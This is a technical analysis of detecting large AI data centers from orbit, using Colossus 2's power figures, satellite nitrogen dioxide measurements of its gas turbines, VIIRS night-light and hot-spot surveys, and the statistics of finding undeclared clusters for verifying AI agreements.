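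In mid-January 2026 Musk announced the launch of Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. On 19 January Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run its planned 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity at about 350 MW and expected the site to reach 1 GW by May, according to the hardware site 3DTested.

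Colossus 2 lacked the electricity, as well as the cooling, to run at a gigawatt in January. Cleanview puts the 27 turbines then in Southaven at 495 MW in total and says that Colossus 2 had no utility power as late as May. Batteries can cover short peaks, but they can't add to the average supply. Musk may, however, have been describing the finished design.

SpaceX later gave its own figures in the filing for its stock-market listing: about 210 MW of "compute power" for a first cluster, 220 MW for a second and more than 400 MW for a further expansion. Epoch AI compared these figures with satellite images and concluded that the first cluster was in place by October 2025, the second by April 2026 and the expansion by June. If those dates are right, only about 210 MW of computing was running when Musk announced a gigawatt.

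The table converts IT power to total power with the ratio of about 1.3 that Epoch AI gave in November 2025.

| 2026 | Company's figure | Epoch AI's IT power | Implied total power | Turbine capacity in Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 GW (Musk) | 239 MW | About 310 MW | About 495 MW |
| April | 1.5 GW (Musk's forecast) | 490 MW | About 640 MW | Not known |
| June | More than 830 MW of compute power (filing) | 946 MW | About 1,230 MW | About 1,300 MW in mid-May |

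The January cooling estimate is the most impressive result because Epoch AI published it months before the company released its figures. The IT power figures in the table are much weaker evidence. Each is about 1.14 times the compute power in the filing, presumably to allow for other equipment, so they can't be used to confirm the filing. For June, Epoch AI also made separate estimates of about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. Both are within about 10% of the listed value, but the analysts already knew what to expect.

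The forecasts were less reliable than the estimates of existing capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW in February. The revised forecast, for May, looks about right, since the implied total passed 1 GW between the April and June images.

Turbines would have been a poor guide to computing capacity at Colossus 1 because the site also had grid power. The number of turbines there fell from 35 to 12 during 2025, while IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, rose from 278 MW in February to 340 MW in November. The local utility was supplying more of the site's electricity, and Cleanview estimates that the site now has 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from turbines.

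### What made this case easier than a hidden site

Everyone knew where to look, because the Memphis chamber of commerce had announced both clusters, so this case is no test of wide-area search.

Much of the detection also depended on local people, who spotted the first turbines, complained about the noise in Southaven and provided a launch site for the drone. Public records gave the number of turbines there and showed that some had been running for months. A hidden site would have no public records and might have no neighbours.

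The thermal surveys would be the hardest evidence to replace. Sharp photographs were enough to count the turbines, but showing that individual turbines were running required heat or gas data from close range. Satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide can't separate one turbine from the next. A rival state that could not fly near the site would need a thermal satellite with very small pixels. Without the April 2025 flight, commercial satellite images could not have disproved the mayor's claim that only 15 turbines were running.

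## Exhaust gases measured from space

A gas turbine's exhaust contains gases that absorb sunlight at wavelengths a spectrometer in orbit can measure, although the exhaust is invisible in photographs and almost transparent to thermal sensors. The most useful are carbon dioxide and the nitrogen oxides (NOx). Nitrogen oxides form when a flame heats air, and satellites detect one of them, nitrogen dioxide. In 2026 two research groups used nitrogen dioxide measurements to study the turbines that power Colossus 2, and one group also searched the contiguous United States without preselecting locations.

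### From missing light to an amount of gas

A spectrometer splits reflected sunlight into many narrow bands. Each gas absorbs some wavelengths more than others, in a pattern known from laboratory measurements. If I₀ is the light that would reach the sensor without the gas, the light that does reach it is

I = I₀ exp(−σS)

where σ is how strongly one molecule absorbs at that wavelength and S is the number of molecules along the light's path, per square centimetre. Software fits the whole pattern at once, which separates the gas from dark or coloured ground. It then divides S by a factor that allows for the slanted path, and this gives the vertical column, or the number of molecules above each square centimetre of ground.

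Average nitrogen dioxide columns near the Southaven turbines peaked at about 5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre in 2026, enough to remove only roughly 0.3% of light at the blue wavelengths the gas absorbs best. Converting the measurement to a vertical column requires an assumption about the gas's height, because the sensor is less sensitive near the ground. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* that the standard assumption comes from a model that does not include new power plants, so columns near one are probably too low.

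Instruments with small pixels measure carbon dioxide and methane in the shortwave infrared, at about 1.6 to 2.4 micrometres. Many use a matched filter, a method described in *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025). The filter estimates the typical spectrum of a scene, then scores each pixel by how closely its difference from that spectrum resembles the gas's absorption pattern. The result is the amount of gas in excess of the surroundings.

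### From a plume to an emission rate

In a steady wind, the amount of gas crossing a line downwind of a plant each second equals the amount the plant releases, apart from any lost to chemical reactions. The emission rate is therefore

Q = U × ∫ ΔΩ dy

where U is the wind speed, ΔΩ is the excess mass of gas above each square metre, and the integral runs across the plume.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used this method on Colossus 2's turbines in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. Suppose the wind blows at 5 metres per second and a cut across the plume contains 19.7 grams of nitrogen dioxide per metre of its length. About 98 grams then cross the line every second, or 354 kg an hour. Some of the NOx is still nitric oxide, which the satellite cannot detect, so the group multiplied by 1.38 to get 489 kg an hour. Their method also gave results that were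 too low by a factor of 1.78 at seven US power plants with monitors in their stacks. Correcting for this gives 489 × 1.78 ≈ 870 kg an hour. (The wind speed and the 19.7 grams are illustrative, but the later figures are the group's own.)

In sharper images, analysts often add up the excess gas across the whole plume and estimate the emission rate as Q = U × M / L, where U is the wind speed, M is the total mass of excess gas and L is the plume's length. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) reports that this method did well in blind tests with methane, and that similar methods agreed with stack monitors for carbon dioxide. Wind is usually the largest source of random error. Gauld and colleagues estimated that the random error of a single pass could exceed 50%, but averaging over several months brought it below 20%.

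### What 1 GW of gas power emits

Burning natural gas releases about 56 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. A 1 GW simple-cycle plant at 38% efficiency burns about 9,500 gigajoules of gas an hour, which emits about 530 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Regulators set NOx limits in parts per million (ppm) of dry exhaust, adjusted to 15% oxygen. Burning a gigajoule of gas produces about 920 cubic metres of exhaust on this basis, which contains 44 grams of NOx at 25 ppm. At that concentration, the same plant emits about 420 kg an hour. US federal rules allow up to 25 ppm from new temporary gas turbines of the size used in Southaven. Selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water, can cut the concentration to 2 ppm.

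| Plant generating 1 GW | Carbon dioxide, tonnes per hour | NOx at 25 ppm, kg per hour | NOx at 2 ppm, kg per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle, 60% efficient | 340 | 260 | 21 |
| Simple-cycle, 38% efficient | 530 | 420 | 33 |
| Simple-cycle, 34% efficient | 600 | 470 | 37 |

The last row is closest to the average US combustion turbine. Qiang and colleagues' inventory for Southaven agrees with it, giving 460 kg of NOx per gigawatt-hour for turbines without catalysts and about 40 kg for those with them. Stack tests in Abilene, Texas, measured only about 20 kg from turbines with catalysts. Reactors, solar farms and wind farms emit none of these gases in normal operation, except from backup generators during tests.

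### Which satellites could detect it

Carbon dioxide is hard to detect, despite the large tonnage, because the air already contains so much of it. In a wind of 5 metres per second, 530 tonnes an hour spread over a plume 2 kilometres wide raises the column by only about 0.2%, or 0.9 ppm on a background of about 425. The 420 kg of NOx an hour, spread over 5 kilometres, would add about 4 × 10¹⁵ molecules of nitrogen dioxide per square centimetre, several times the usual column over remote land. Nitrogen dioxide lasts only hours, so little of it builds up far from its sources.

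Two instruments provide most of the nitrogen dioxide data. TROPOMI, on a European satellite, covers the world about once a day in the early afternoon. TEMPO, a NASA instrument in geostationary orbit, observes North America up to 12 times a day (Goldberg, 2026). Both need sunlight and fairly clear skies.

| Instrument | Gas | Pixel size | Detection limit or record | 1 GW gas plant on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
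| TROPOMI | Nitrogen dioxide | 3.5 × 5.5 km | About 110–400 kg of NOx an hour | Likely at 25 ppm, not at 2 ppm |
| TEMPO | Nitrogen dioxide | 2 × 4.5 km | About 100–400 kg of NOx an hour over four months | Likely at 25 ppm, not at 2 ppm |
| OCO-2 and OCO-3 (NASA) | Carbon dioxide | About 2 km² | Very large plants, on occasional passes | Only on a lucky pass |
| EMIT, PRISMA, Tanager-1 | Carbon dioxide, methane | 30–60 m | Some large plants measured; no general carbon dioxide limit | Possible at a known site |
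| Vanguard (GHGSat) | Carbon dioxide | Tens of metres | Target of about 100 tonnes an hour | Possible at a known site, but often missed |
| GHGSat's methane satellites | Methane | About 50 m | Roughly 100 kg of methane an hour | Engines likely, turbines unlikely |

Satellite estimates of carbon dioxide emissions are sparse even for known power plants. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* describes a study that obtained only 20 usable estimates for 14 large plants from four years of OCO-2 data, because the satellite measures a narrow strip and clouds spoil many passes.

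GHGSat, a Canadian company, launched Vanguard in November 2023 to measure carbon dioxide from individual sites. A 1 GW plant emits three to five times the satellite's target threshold given in a company presentation (McKeever 2025). But ESA's *GHGSat/C-10 Vanguard CO2 Quality Assessment Summary* reports only 33 definite and 6 probable detections in 220 observations of US power plants. Some of the plants may have been idle or too small, so this is not a detection rate for gigawatt plants. Even a gigawatt plant's signal would be close to the measurement precision of 1–2%. If the plant's 530 tonnes of carbon dioxide were in a plume 200 metres wide, they would raise the column by about 2%. The exhaust of dozens of turbines spread over 500 metres would raise it by less than 1%.

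Europe's planned CO2M satellites should cover more ground, but the first will not launch before late 2027, according to *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite* (2026). In the meantime, researchers use nitrogen dioxide to help find and interpret carbon dioxide plumes. Deb and Das combined the two gases in a model covering more than 71 power plants in *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025). Catalysts would make nitrogen dioxide much less useful for this purpose, because they remove it and leave the carbon dioxide.

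Methane could reveal some sites. GHGSat has 12 satellites that measure it, according to *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025). Turbines burn nearly all their fuel, so 1 GW of them would emit perhaps 40 kg of methane an hour. Gas engines typically leave 1–3% of their fuel unburned, which at 1 GW would be about 1.6–5 tonnes of methane an hour. A site with hundreds of engines could therefore be easier to detect by its methane than by its carbon dioxide, although in a gas field the methane might be mistaken for a leak from a well or compressor station.

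### Separating the turbines from Memphis

The first satellite results from Memphis were inconclusive. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared nitrogen dioxide levels before and after June 2024, when xAI announced Colossus 1. The average rose by 3% and peak levels around the site by 79%, but peaks depend heavily on the weather, and a Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) gas power station stands 1.7 kilometres away. Qiang and colleagues later found a small increase at Colossus 1, but because of the power station they did not attribute it to xAI.

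Southaven was a better test because the fleet was larger and TEMPO's record covered the same months before the turbines arrived. Qiang and colleagues took the average column within 5 kilometres of the turbines and subtracted that of a comparison area 10–20 kilometres away. They compared each scan from April to July 2026 with scans from the same hour and date in 2024 and 2025. The difference between the two areas had grown by 1.1 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, about half the earlier average near the site. In August and September the increase was 2.7 × 10¹⁵.

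Wind provided the best evidence that the turbines were responsible. The group rotated every scan so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then compared the downwind side with the upwind side. Extra gas from the site should follow the winds of 2026 and no other year. The contrast grew by 1.51 × 10¹⁵ with the 2026 winds, but by only 0.06 and 0.25 × 10¹⁵ with those of 2024 and 2025. The increase was also largest in weak winds, as expected near a local source, and fell by half within about 4 kilometres.

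Stack monitors at another TVA gas plant, 1.5 kilometres from the turbines, showed little change. In the group's simulation, that plant and the one near Colossus 1 would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported to explain the increase. Construction was not the cause either, since the same method found no increase around a large data center being built in Louisiana.

Gauld and colleagues instead accounted for the city's pollution by subtracting an average map from before the turbines arrived. They first detected a plume in December 2025. Both studies make a strong case that the turbines caused the increase, but their estimates of how much NOx the turbines emit differ.

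### How much were the turbines emitting?

Gauld and colleagues' estimate of 870 ± 165 kg an hour is an average for the period after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kg an hour for April to July from the turbines' reported running hours and typical emission factors, not from the satellite data. Gas deliveries and stack tests of similar turbines gave 181–309 kg an hour for mid-July to September.

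The running hours imply that turbines without catalysts generated about 460 MW on average. They would have to release about 1.9 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour to emit 870 kg an hour. Gas turbines with no NOx controls typically release about 1.6 kg per megawatt-hour, so the lower estimate is more plausible.

However, Qiang and colleagues' own simulation supports the higher one. It suggests that the neighbouring TVA plant would need to emit 65 times its reported amount to produce the observed increase. Gauld and colleagues put that plant's average at 21 kg an hour, so a source in nearly the same place would have to emit well over 1,000 kg an hour. Either the turbines were much dirtier or ran much more than the records suggest, or both groups' plume calculations overestimate emissions. Continuous monitors in the stacks would settle the question, but the temporary turbines are not required to have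 them.

The disagreement also affects the detection limit. Qiang and colleagues estimate that they could have detected about 100 kg an hour, or 150 kg more reliably, but they scaled this limit from their emission figure of 216 kg an hour. If the true rate was 870 kg an hour, the limit rises from 100 to about 400. A gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines at 25 ppm would be easy to detect with a limit of 100 kg an hour but marginal with a limit of 400.

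### Searching without a known location

Qiang and colleagues also used TEMPO to search the contiguous United States for places where nitrogen dioxide had risen from its 2024 and 2025 levels and stayed high for several months. They ran the search with 60 combinations of settings, 52 of which produced a usable ranking for Southaven. Southaven ranked first in 22 of those, including all 12 that used the full period from April to July, and second in the other 30, always behind a Colorado wildfire.

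This is the best evidence so far that a satellite search could find a large self-powered cluster without a tip. The researchers knew about Southaven when they designed the search, but the results hardly depended on its settings.

The search worked because the source was new. When the group ranked places by 2026 levels instead of by change, Southaven came ninth, behind long-standing industrial centres. A cluster built beside an old steelworks, or one that had been running since before the satellite record began, would be much harder to pick out. A high rank by change shows only that something has started burning fuel. A new power station for a city could produce the same plume, so an analyst would need images of the site to tell what used the electricity.

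Another weakness was that Qiang and colleagues' method could not have detected the increase until May 2026, when the fleet reached 1.5 GW. The first turbines had arrived in August 2025. Seven of the first eight had catalysts, and estimated emissions stayed near or below the detection limit for months.

TEMPO covers only North America, so a search elsewhere would have to rely mostly on TROPOMI or on other geostationary instruments. *Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)* (Beirle, Borger and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,139 NOx sources found worldwide with TROPOMI, most of which match power plants. The method multiplies each column by the wind to get a flow of gas, then finds places where more flows out than in. The difference, corrected for gas lost to chemical reactions, is the local emission rate. Beirle's group estimated in 2019 that the method could detect emissions of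 about 400 kg an hour, or about 110 kg an hour in ideal conditions. A dry, sunny desert with little other pollution is close to ideal, so a plant without catalysts would be easier to find in such a remote place.

Catalysts are the obvious countermeasure. Fourteen of Southaven's mobile turbines had them, so they are practical even when a plant is built quickly. Qiang and colleagues found no clear increase at Abilene, where a permit application listed ten turbines, all with catalysts. Southaven's permanent plant will have a capacity of about 1.2 GW, but Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect the 47 kg an hour that its permit allows.

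### Climate TRACE's estimates of plant activity

Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions worldwide, infers power plants' carbon dioxide emissions from their water vapour plumes. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* describes the machine-learning software that the coalition's researchers developed for this. Some of its models also use Landsat's thermal bands. A second set of models combines the results from single images into an estimate of a plant's output over 30 days, which the researchers multiply by the typical emission rate for the plant's fuel and technology.

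The typical error for a plant's annual output was 1.75 terawatt-hours, equal to 200 MW running all year, or a fifth of the output of a steady 1 GW plant. The typical error for carbon dioxide was 2.04 million tonnes a year, while 1 GW of gas power emits 3–4.7 million tonnes a year. These figures are mostly for coal plants, so they are only a rough guide to the errors for gas turbines.

The method also starts from a list of known plants, and the researchers applied it to plants that emitted 32% of global power-plant carbon dioxide in 2015–2022. For other plants, the Climate TRACE coalition draws on existing datasets and fills the gaps with other kinds of estimate (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025, *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*). The coalition's figure for a listed gas plant may therefore include no satellite evidence that the plant is running, and an undeclared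 plant would not appear in the data.

### Plumes over water

The published detection limits are for sources on land. Water reflects very little shortwave infrared, so satellites can usually measure carbon dioxide or methane over the sea only where sunlight glints off the surface towards them. Nitrogen dioxide is easier to measure there because the air itself scatters enough blue light. TEMIS's *NOx emissions archive of TROPOMI* lists a 2018 study that used satellite data to estimate shipping emissions over Chinese seas.

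Ships would be the main source of confusion. A large marine diesel engine without a catalyst emits about 14 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, so a container ship using 30 MW emits about 420 kg an hour, as much as a gigawatt of gas turbines at 25 ppm. A floating cluster generating 1 GW with these diesels would emit 14 tonnes an hour and should be very conspicuous. A gas-turbine cluster of the same output would look like a single large ship, but would stay in place. Averaging months of images would distinguish the turbine cluster from moving ships, as with warm-water plumes, but not from offshore oil and gas platforms, many of which run turbines in the same place for decades.

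## Night lights and hot-spot surveys

Oil and gas platforms, which can look like a gas-powered cluster in nitrogen dioxide maps, also stand out at night because of their lamps and flares. Weather satellites record this light over the whole Earth every night with the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS). Analysts use VIIRS data to map electric lighting and to find hot spots, which are sources much hotter than their surroundings that fill only part of a pixel.

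### How the day/night band records light

VIIRS's day/night band measures visible and near-infrared light, at about 0.5 to 0.9 micrometres, and amplifies it up to a million times. It is designed to show clouds by moonlight, but it also detects lamps, fires and gas flares, according to Zhizhin's *Shifting Landscapes* (2025). Each pixel is 742 metres wide, so a whole data center may fit in one. Each satellite images a strip 3,000 kilometres wide and passes over most places shortly after midnight.

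The band can detect very faint light. *Extending Nighttime Combustion Source Detection Limits with Short Wavelength VIIRS Data* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2019) estimates its detection limit, based on fishing boats off Indonesia, at 0.567 nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle). That amounts to 10–20 watts of upward light from a whole pixel. Floodlights pointed at the ground would have to draw a few hundred watts to produce this much, less than a millionth of what a gigawatt cluster uses.

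Moonlit clouds, snow and pale ground can be brighter than this. The Earth Observation Group at the Colorado School of Mines therefore discards moonlit and cloudy data and averages the rest for its monthly and annual maps, as Elvidge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe in *A comprehensive global mapping of offshore lighting*. The Moon is up during about half of all passes, so a place with average cloud cover has roughly five usable nights a month. NASA keeps the moonlit nights in its Black Marble maps by estimating how much moonlight the ground reflects and subtracting it. The Earth Observation Group's boat-detection software also runs every night, with a higher threshold in moonlight to avoid mistaking clouds for boats.

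### A new light on land or at sea

A floodlit construction site in dark country appears as a shapeless bright patch one or a few pixels across. A fire can look the same on a single night. In one part of central India in 2015, the day/night band recorded 133,551 fire pixels that VIIRS's infrared bands had missed. But fires move or die out within days, while a building site normally stays lit for months.

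At sea, a lit platform appears as a point of light in the same place month after month. Fishing boats form diffuse clusters that usually come and go with the seasons, and large flares produce wide circles of glow that can hide smaller lights nearby. Elvidge and colleagues found light in only 1.34% of the world's offshore area between 2012 and 2022, so a new, permanent light almost anywhere else would stand out. An analyst would need to look for one in the boat-detection data, because the filters used to make the annual maps remove nearly 80% of offshore detections, although they remove platforms less often than boats.

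### Detention camps in Xinjiang

From mid-2019, China's government frequently suggested that its mass detention programme in Xinjiang had largely ended. RAND researchers Robinson and Mann (2021) used night lights to check this in *Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting*. They started from 380 known or suspected facilities that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had located. For every month from January 2014 to May 2020, they averaged the light within 200 metres, 500 metres or 1 kilometre of each facility, then smoothed the results over ten months. They counted a rise or fall only if it lasted at least six months.

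Construction was easy to see in the night lights. About 69% of the facilities began a long period of brightening between 2016 and early 2019, and by the end of it they were 370% brighter on average. One of the clearest cases was a camp on formerly empty land in Turpan, which brightened rapidly from early 2017.

Closures were much harder to identify. In *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?* (Robinson and Mann, 2021), they sorted the facilities by how their lighting had changed:

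| Change in lighting, 2014–2020 | Facilities |
|---|---|
| Kept growing | 170 |
| Stable | 53 |
| Grew, then fell part of the way back | 106 |
| Grew, then fell to about the original level | 51 |

The researchers considered only the last 51 to be possible closures and examined nearly 400 sharper satellite images of them. The images supported closure at just 11, where they showed demolition, empty car parks or uncleared snow. At one camp that had dimmed throughout 2019, an image from May 2020 shows three queues of people in the courtyard. Where the images were inconclusive, the researchers assumed the facility was still open.

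The lights may also have made some closed facilities look active. Robinson and Mann did not check images of the other 329 facilities in the same way, and they counted three as active that ASPI had judged decommissioned. A circle with a 200-metre radius covers less than a quarter of a VIIRS pixel, so a neighbour's lights can easily affect the result. Robinson and Mann resampled the data to a 30-metre grid, but resampling doesn't add detail.

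Many of the 51 facilities probably dimmed because the builders had left. An AI cluster might do the same, since crews floodlight a building site for months but a finished data center needs few people outdoors. Night lights are therefore better for dating construction than for showing whether the chips are running. They are also useless for estimating a site's power use, because the lamps account for so little of it. An operator could shield the lamps, or switch them off when the satellites pass, without affecting the computers, so a dark site could be running at full power.

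### Fitting a temperature to a hot spot

Heat is harder to switch off than lights. The Earth Observation Group's VIIRS Nightfire software looks for hot sources in four bands, from about 0.9 to 2.25 micrometres, that normally measure reflected sunlight. At night, ground at ordinary temperatures emits almost nothing at these wavelengths, so the images are almost entirely sensor noise. The software flags any pixel more than four standard deviations above the image's average. It also looks for pixels whose readings in two bands near 4 micrometres don't match the usual relationship for ground and cloud.

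Nightfire then applies the mixed-pixel formula used earlier for thermal images to several bands at once. It adjusts the hot source's temperature H, the cool background's temperature G and the fraction f of the pixel that the source fills until the calculated curve fits the readings. The source's area, A, is f times the pixel's area, and the power the source radiates is σAH⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant.

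At the shortest wavelengths the background is negligible, so two readings are enough to estimate a source's temperature and area. Suppose a pixel's radiance is 0.134 watts per square metre per steradian per micrometre at 1.6 micrometres and 0.106 at 2.25. The ratio of 1.27 corresponds to a source at about 1,800 K (1,530 °C), which is typical of a gas flare. If a source that hot filled the pixel, the radiance at 1.6 micrometres would be about 77,400. The flare therefore fills one part in 576,000 of the pixel, or about 1 square metre, and radiates 0.6 MW. A source at 500 °C would give a ratio of only 0.2.

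### Would Nightfire detect gas turbines?

Elvidge and colleagues' 2019 paper gives a detection threshold for each band. The table shows the smallest detectable source for two of these thresholds, calculated using Planck's law and assuming clear air and a perfect emitter directly below the satellite.

| Source temperature | Area needed at 2.25 micrometres | Area needed at 1.6 micrometres |
|---|---|---|
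| 400 °C | 86 m² | 1,100 m² |
| 500 °C | 25 m² | 200 m² |
| 600 °C | 10 m² | 53 m² |
| 1,500 °C (gas flare) | 0.2 m² | 0.3 m² |

A single turbine at 500 °C would almost certainly be too small to detect. If each stack opening is 5 square metres, as assumed earlier for Memphis, five running turbines in the same pixel would reach the detection limit at 2.25 micrometres, and 40 would at 1.6 micrometres. A dense fleet like the one in Southaven might therefore be detectable under good night-time conditions.

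Real turbines would be harder to detect than the table suggests. The exhaust gas emits little in these bands, and the metal around it is cooler than the gas. A drop from 500 °C to 400 °C more than triples the area needed for detection at 2.25 micrometres. Pixels at the edge of the satellite's strip cover about four times as much ground as those at the centre, which raises the detection limits by the same factor. A source must be detected in at least two bands for Nightfire to calculate its temperature, so a turbine fleet just above the limit at 2.25 micrometres would also have to show up in the bands near 4 micrometres.

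Flares would make detection even harder in a gas field, which is a natural place to build an off-grid plant. At 2.25 micrometres, one square metre of flare is as bright as 115 square metres of metal at 500 °C.

Other designs would be undetectable. A combined-cycle plant's stacks, at 100 °C, would need openings totalling about 18 hectares to reach the detection limit at 2.25 micrometres. Reactors and data halls have no large exposed surfaces hot enough to register. Even if Nightfire detected a gas plant, the signal would not be enough to estimate the plant's output, because the 25 square metres of hot metal needed for a detection radiate about 0.5 MW, while a 1 GW simple-cycle plant loses 1.6 GW as heat.

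### Catalogues of industrial hot spots

Flares, steel mills and other very hot sources are much easier to find. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2023) catalogues nearly 20,000 sites in 143 countries from 11 years of Nightfire data. The United States has 6,094 of them, China 2,848 and Russia 2,280.

The main challenge was to remove vegetation fires, by far the most common detections. The group divided the Earth into 2.9 billion grid cells and kept those where a source appeared in at least 2% of cloud-free observations, or 1% if the source's average temperature was above 1,300 K. They then looked for tight clusters of detections around a fixed point.

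| Type of site | Number |
|---|---|
| Flares in oil and gas fields | 13,449 |
| Flares at refineries and other processing sites | 1,535 |
| Metalworks, mostly steel mills | 1,732 |
| Industrial, type not yet determined | 1,344 |
| Coal mines and coal-fired power stations | 558 |
| Not identified | 528 |
| Sawmills and other wood plants | 297 |
| Landfill sites | 279 |
| Volcanoes | 92 |
| Cement works | 83 |
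| Greenhouses and unique sites | 8 |

The catalogue has no category for gas-turbine plants, but this is weak evidence that Nightfire can't detect them. The group labelled sites by matching them to existing lists, which covered coal plants but not gas plants. Any turbines could be among the 1,872 industrial sites of undetermined type and unidentified sources. The catalogue also relies on detections at 1.6 micrometres, because VIIRS did not record the more sensitive 2.25-micrometre band at night until late 2017. The number of active sites in China and India jumped when that band was added, so a new catalogue based on it might include some turbine fleets. Checking Nightfire's records for Southaven would be a simple first test.

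Newer work has concentrated on flares. *VIIRS Nightfire Super-Resolution Method for Multiyear Cataloging of Natural Gas Flaring Sites* (Zhizhin, Elvidge and colleagues, 2026) found about twice as many active flares as the usual annual catalogues list. Despite the large pixels, the method could locate a flare to within about 50 metres, because the pixels fall in slightly different places on each pass and their centres cluster around the source. The 2025 preprint lists 25,045 flares in oil and gas fields. The search for candidate areas used only detections above 1,200 K (about 930 °C), which would have excluded turbines on their own.

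The catalogue includes all 46 gas-liquefaction terminals on the researchers' list. This is good evidence that Nightfire rarely misses a large industrial flare, although the team had to correct the listed positions of some terminals and removed one that had no visible flare stack. The terminals' locations were public, but the search for flares did not depend on them.

An update for April to July 2025 found 1,625 new hot spots, of which 1,080 had average temperatures of 1,300 K or less. That is about 400 new sources a month worldwide, few enough for a government to examine each one in a sharper image. Zhizhin and colleagues classify new flares with the help of an AI model, which suggests a type based on the location, a daytime image and the detection history. Experts make the final decision.

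Nightfire's records also show when activity changes. The number of hot spots in Yemen fell sharply in March 2015, when aerial bombing began. At an offshore site in Mexico, the flare largely went out in late 2021 but a cooler source remained, possibly because the operator had started using the gas. A cluster that ran on previously flared gas could leave a similar trace. However, seasonal gaps can look like a shutdown, because summer twilight hides many Russian sites from May to July and monsoon clouds do the same in India.

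Both kinds of survey cost little to use because the satellites already collect the data for weather forecasting. The Earth Observation Group processes 150 gigabytes from each satellite every night in near-real time, according to Elvidge's *VIIRS Nightfire (VNF)* (2025), and the group's *EOG Web Map Service* provides the site catalogue and nightly histories. A new light in an empty desert, or a hot spot where no flare is known, would justify ordering a sharper image. A place with neither shouldn't be ruled out, since a reactor-powered cluster with shielded lamps might not show up in either survey.

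## Finding a site that nobody has declared

An analyst searching satellite data for lights, hot spots and nitrogen dioxide will find thousands of candidate sites, almost all of which have an innocent explanation. A government looking for an undeclared cluster would have to narrow these to one site it could name with some confidence. Nobody appears to have published a complete search of this kind for AI data centers, so the evidence comes from partial tests and arithmetic.

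### From survey to identification

The search would start with satellites that routinely image everything. Analysts would look for changes, such as a new source of nitrogen dioxide, a new hot spot, lights in a previously dark area, or land that someone has cleared and built on since the last Sentinel-2 image. Different designs would show up in different data. Gas turbines without catalysts would appear in the nitrogen dioxide maps, while a reactor-powered site might be noticeable only during construction.

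The analysts would then merge the results into a candidate list and remove every place they could match to a registered power station, oil field, factory or data center. Thousands could remain, because the Nightfire catalogue alone has nearly 20,000 hot spots. Maps help rank them, because a gas-fired cluster needs a pipeline or tankers and a water-cooled one needs a river, a lake or a coast.

The next step is to examine each candidate in sharper images. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $15, sharp images of all of China would cost about $144 million, while images of 10 square kilometres around each of 10,000 candidates would cost $1.5 million. Even a large state's own satellites can't photograph everything.

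The last step is to identify any site that still looks suspicious.

The search can miss a hidden cluster at any step. Suppose the survey has an 80% chance of detecting it, the analysts have a 90% chance of keeping it on the list, the close look has a 95% chance of showing something suspicious, and the analysts then have an 80% chance of identifying it correctly. The chance that all four steps succeed is only about 55%.

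### False alarms in a list of 10,000

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when hidden clusters are rare. Suppose the list has 10,000 candidates, exactly one of which is a hidden cluster. A test that flags the cluster 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would produce about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999).

If p is the share of candidates that are hidden clusters, s the chance that the test flags a cluster and f the chance that it flags anything else, the chance that a flagged site is a cluster is

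ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With these numbers it is 0.9%. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged sites, would reduce the false alarms to about one if its errors were independent of the first test's.

| Independent tests passed | False alarms left | Chance that the cluster is still on the list | Chance that a remaining site is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 100% | 0.01% |
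| 1 | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 86% | 99% |

Satellite tests are unlikely to be that independent. A photograph and a thermal image both pick out large halls with a lot of cooling, so a bitcoin mine that passes one test will probably pass the other. If 20 of the 100 false alarms are bitcoin mines or ordinary data centers that any overhead test would flag, two tests would leave about 21 false alarms. Each remaining site would then have a 4% chance of being the cluster.

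The same cause can also make a site harder to detect in both photographs and thermal images. Releasing the heat through underwater pipes instead of rooftop chillers makes the site harder to recognise in either, and a cloudy season blocks both. The 90% in the table is therefore optimistic.

Evidence from sources other than satellites is more likely to be independent of the satellite images. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and infrared images to help find hidden data centers "especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites". They also suggest using the records of companies that supply data center equipment. These records could help distinguish a data center from a bitcoin mine, which would look similar from above but would not have ordered the same network switches.

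### The 10-megawatt finding

In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer publicly released a classifier that recognises data centers automatically. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed four sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

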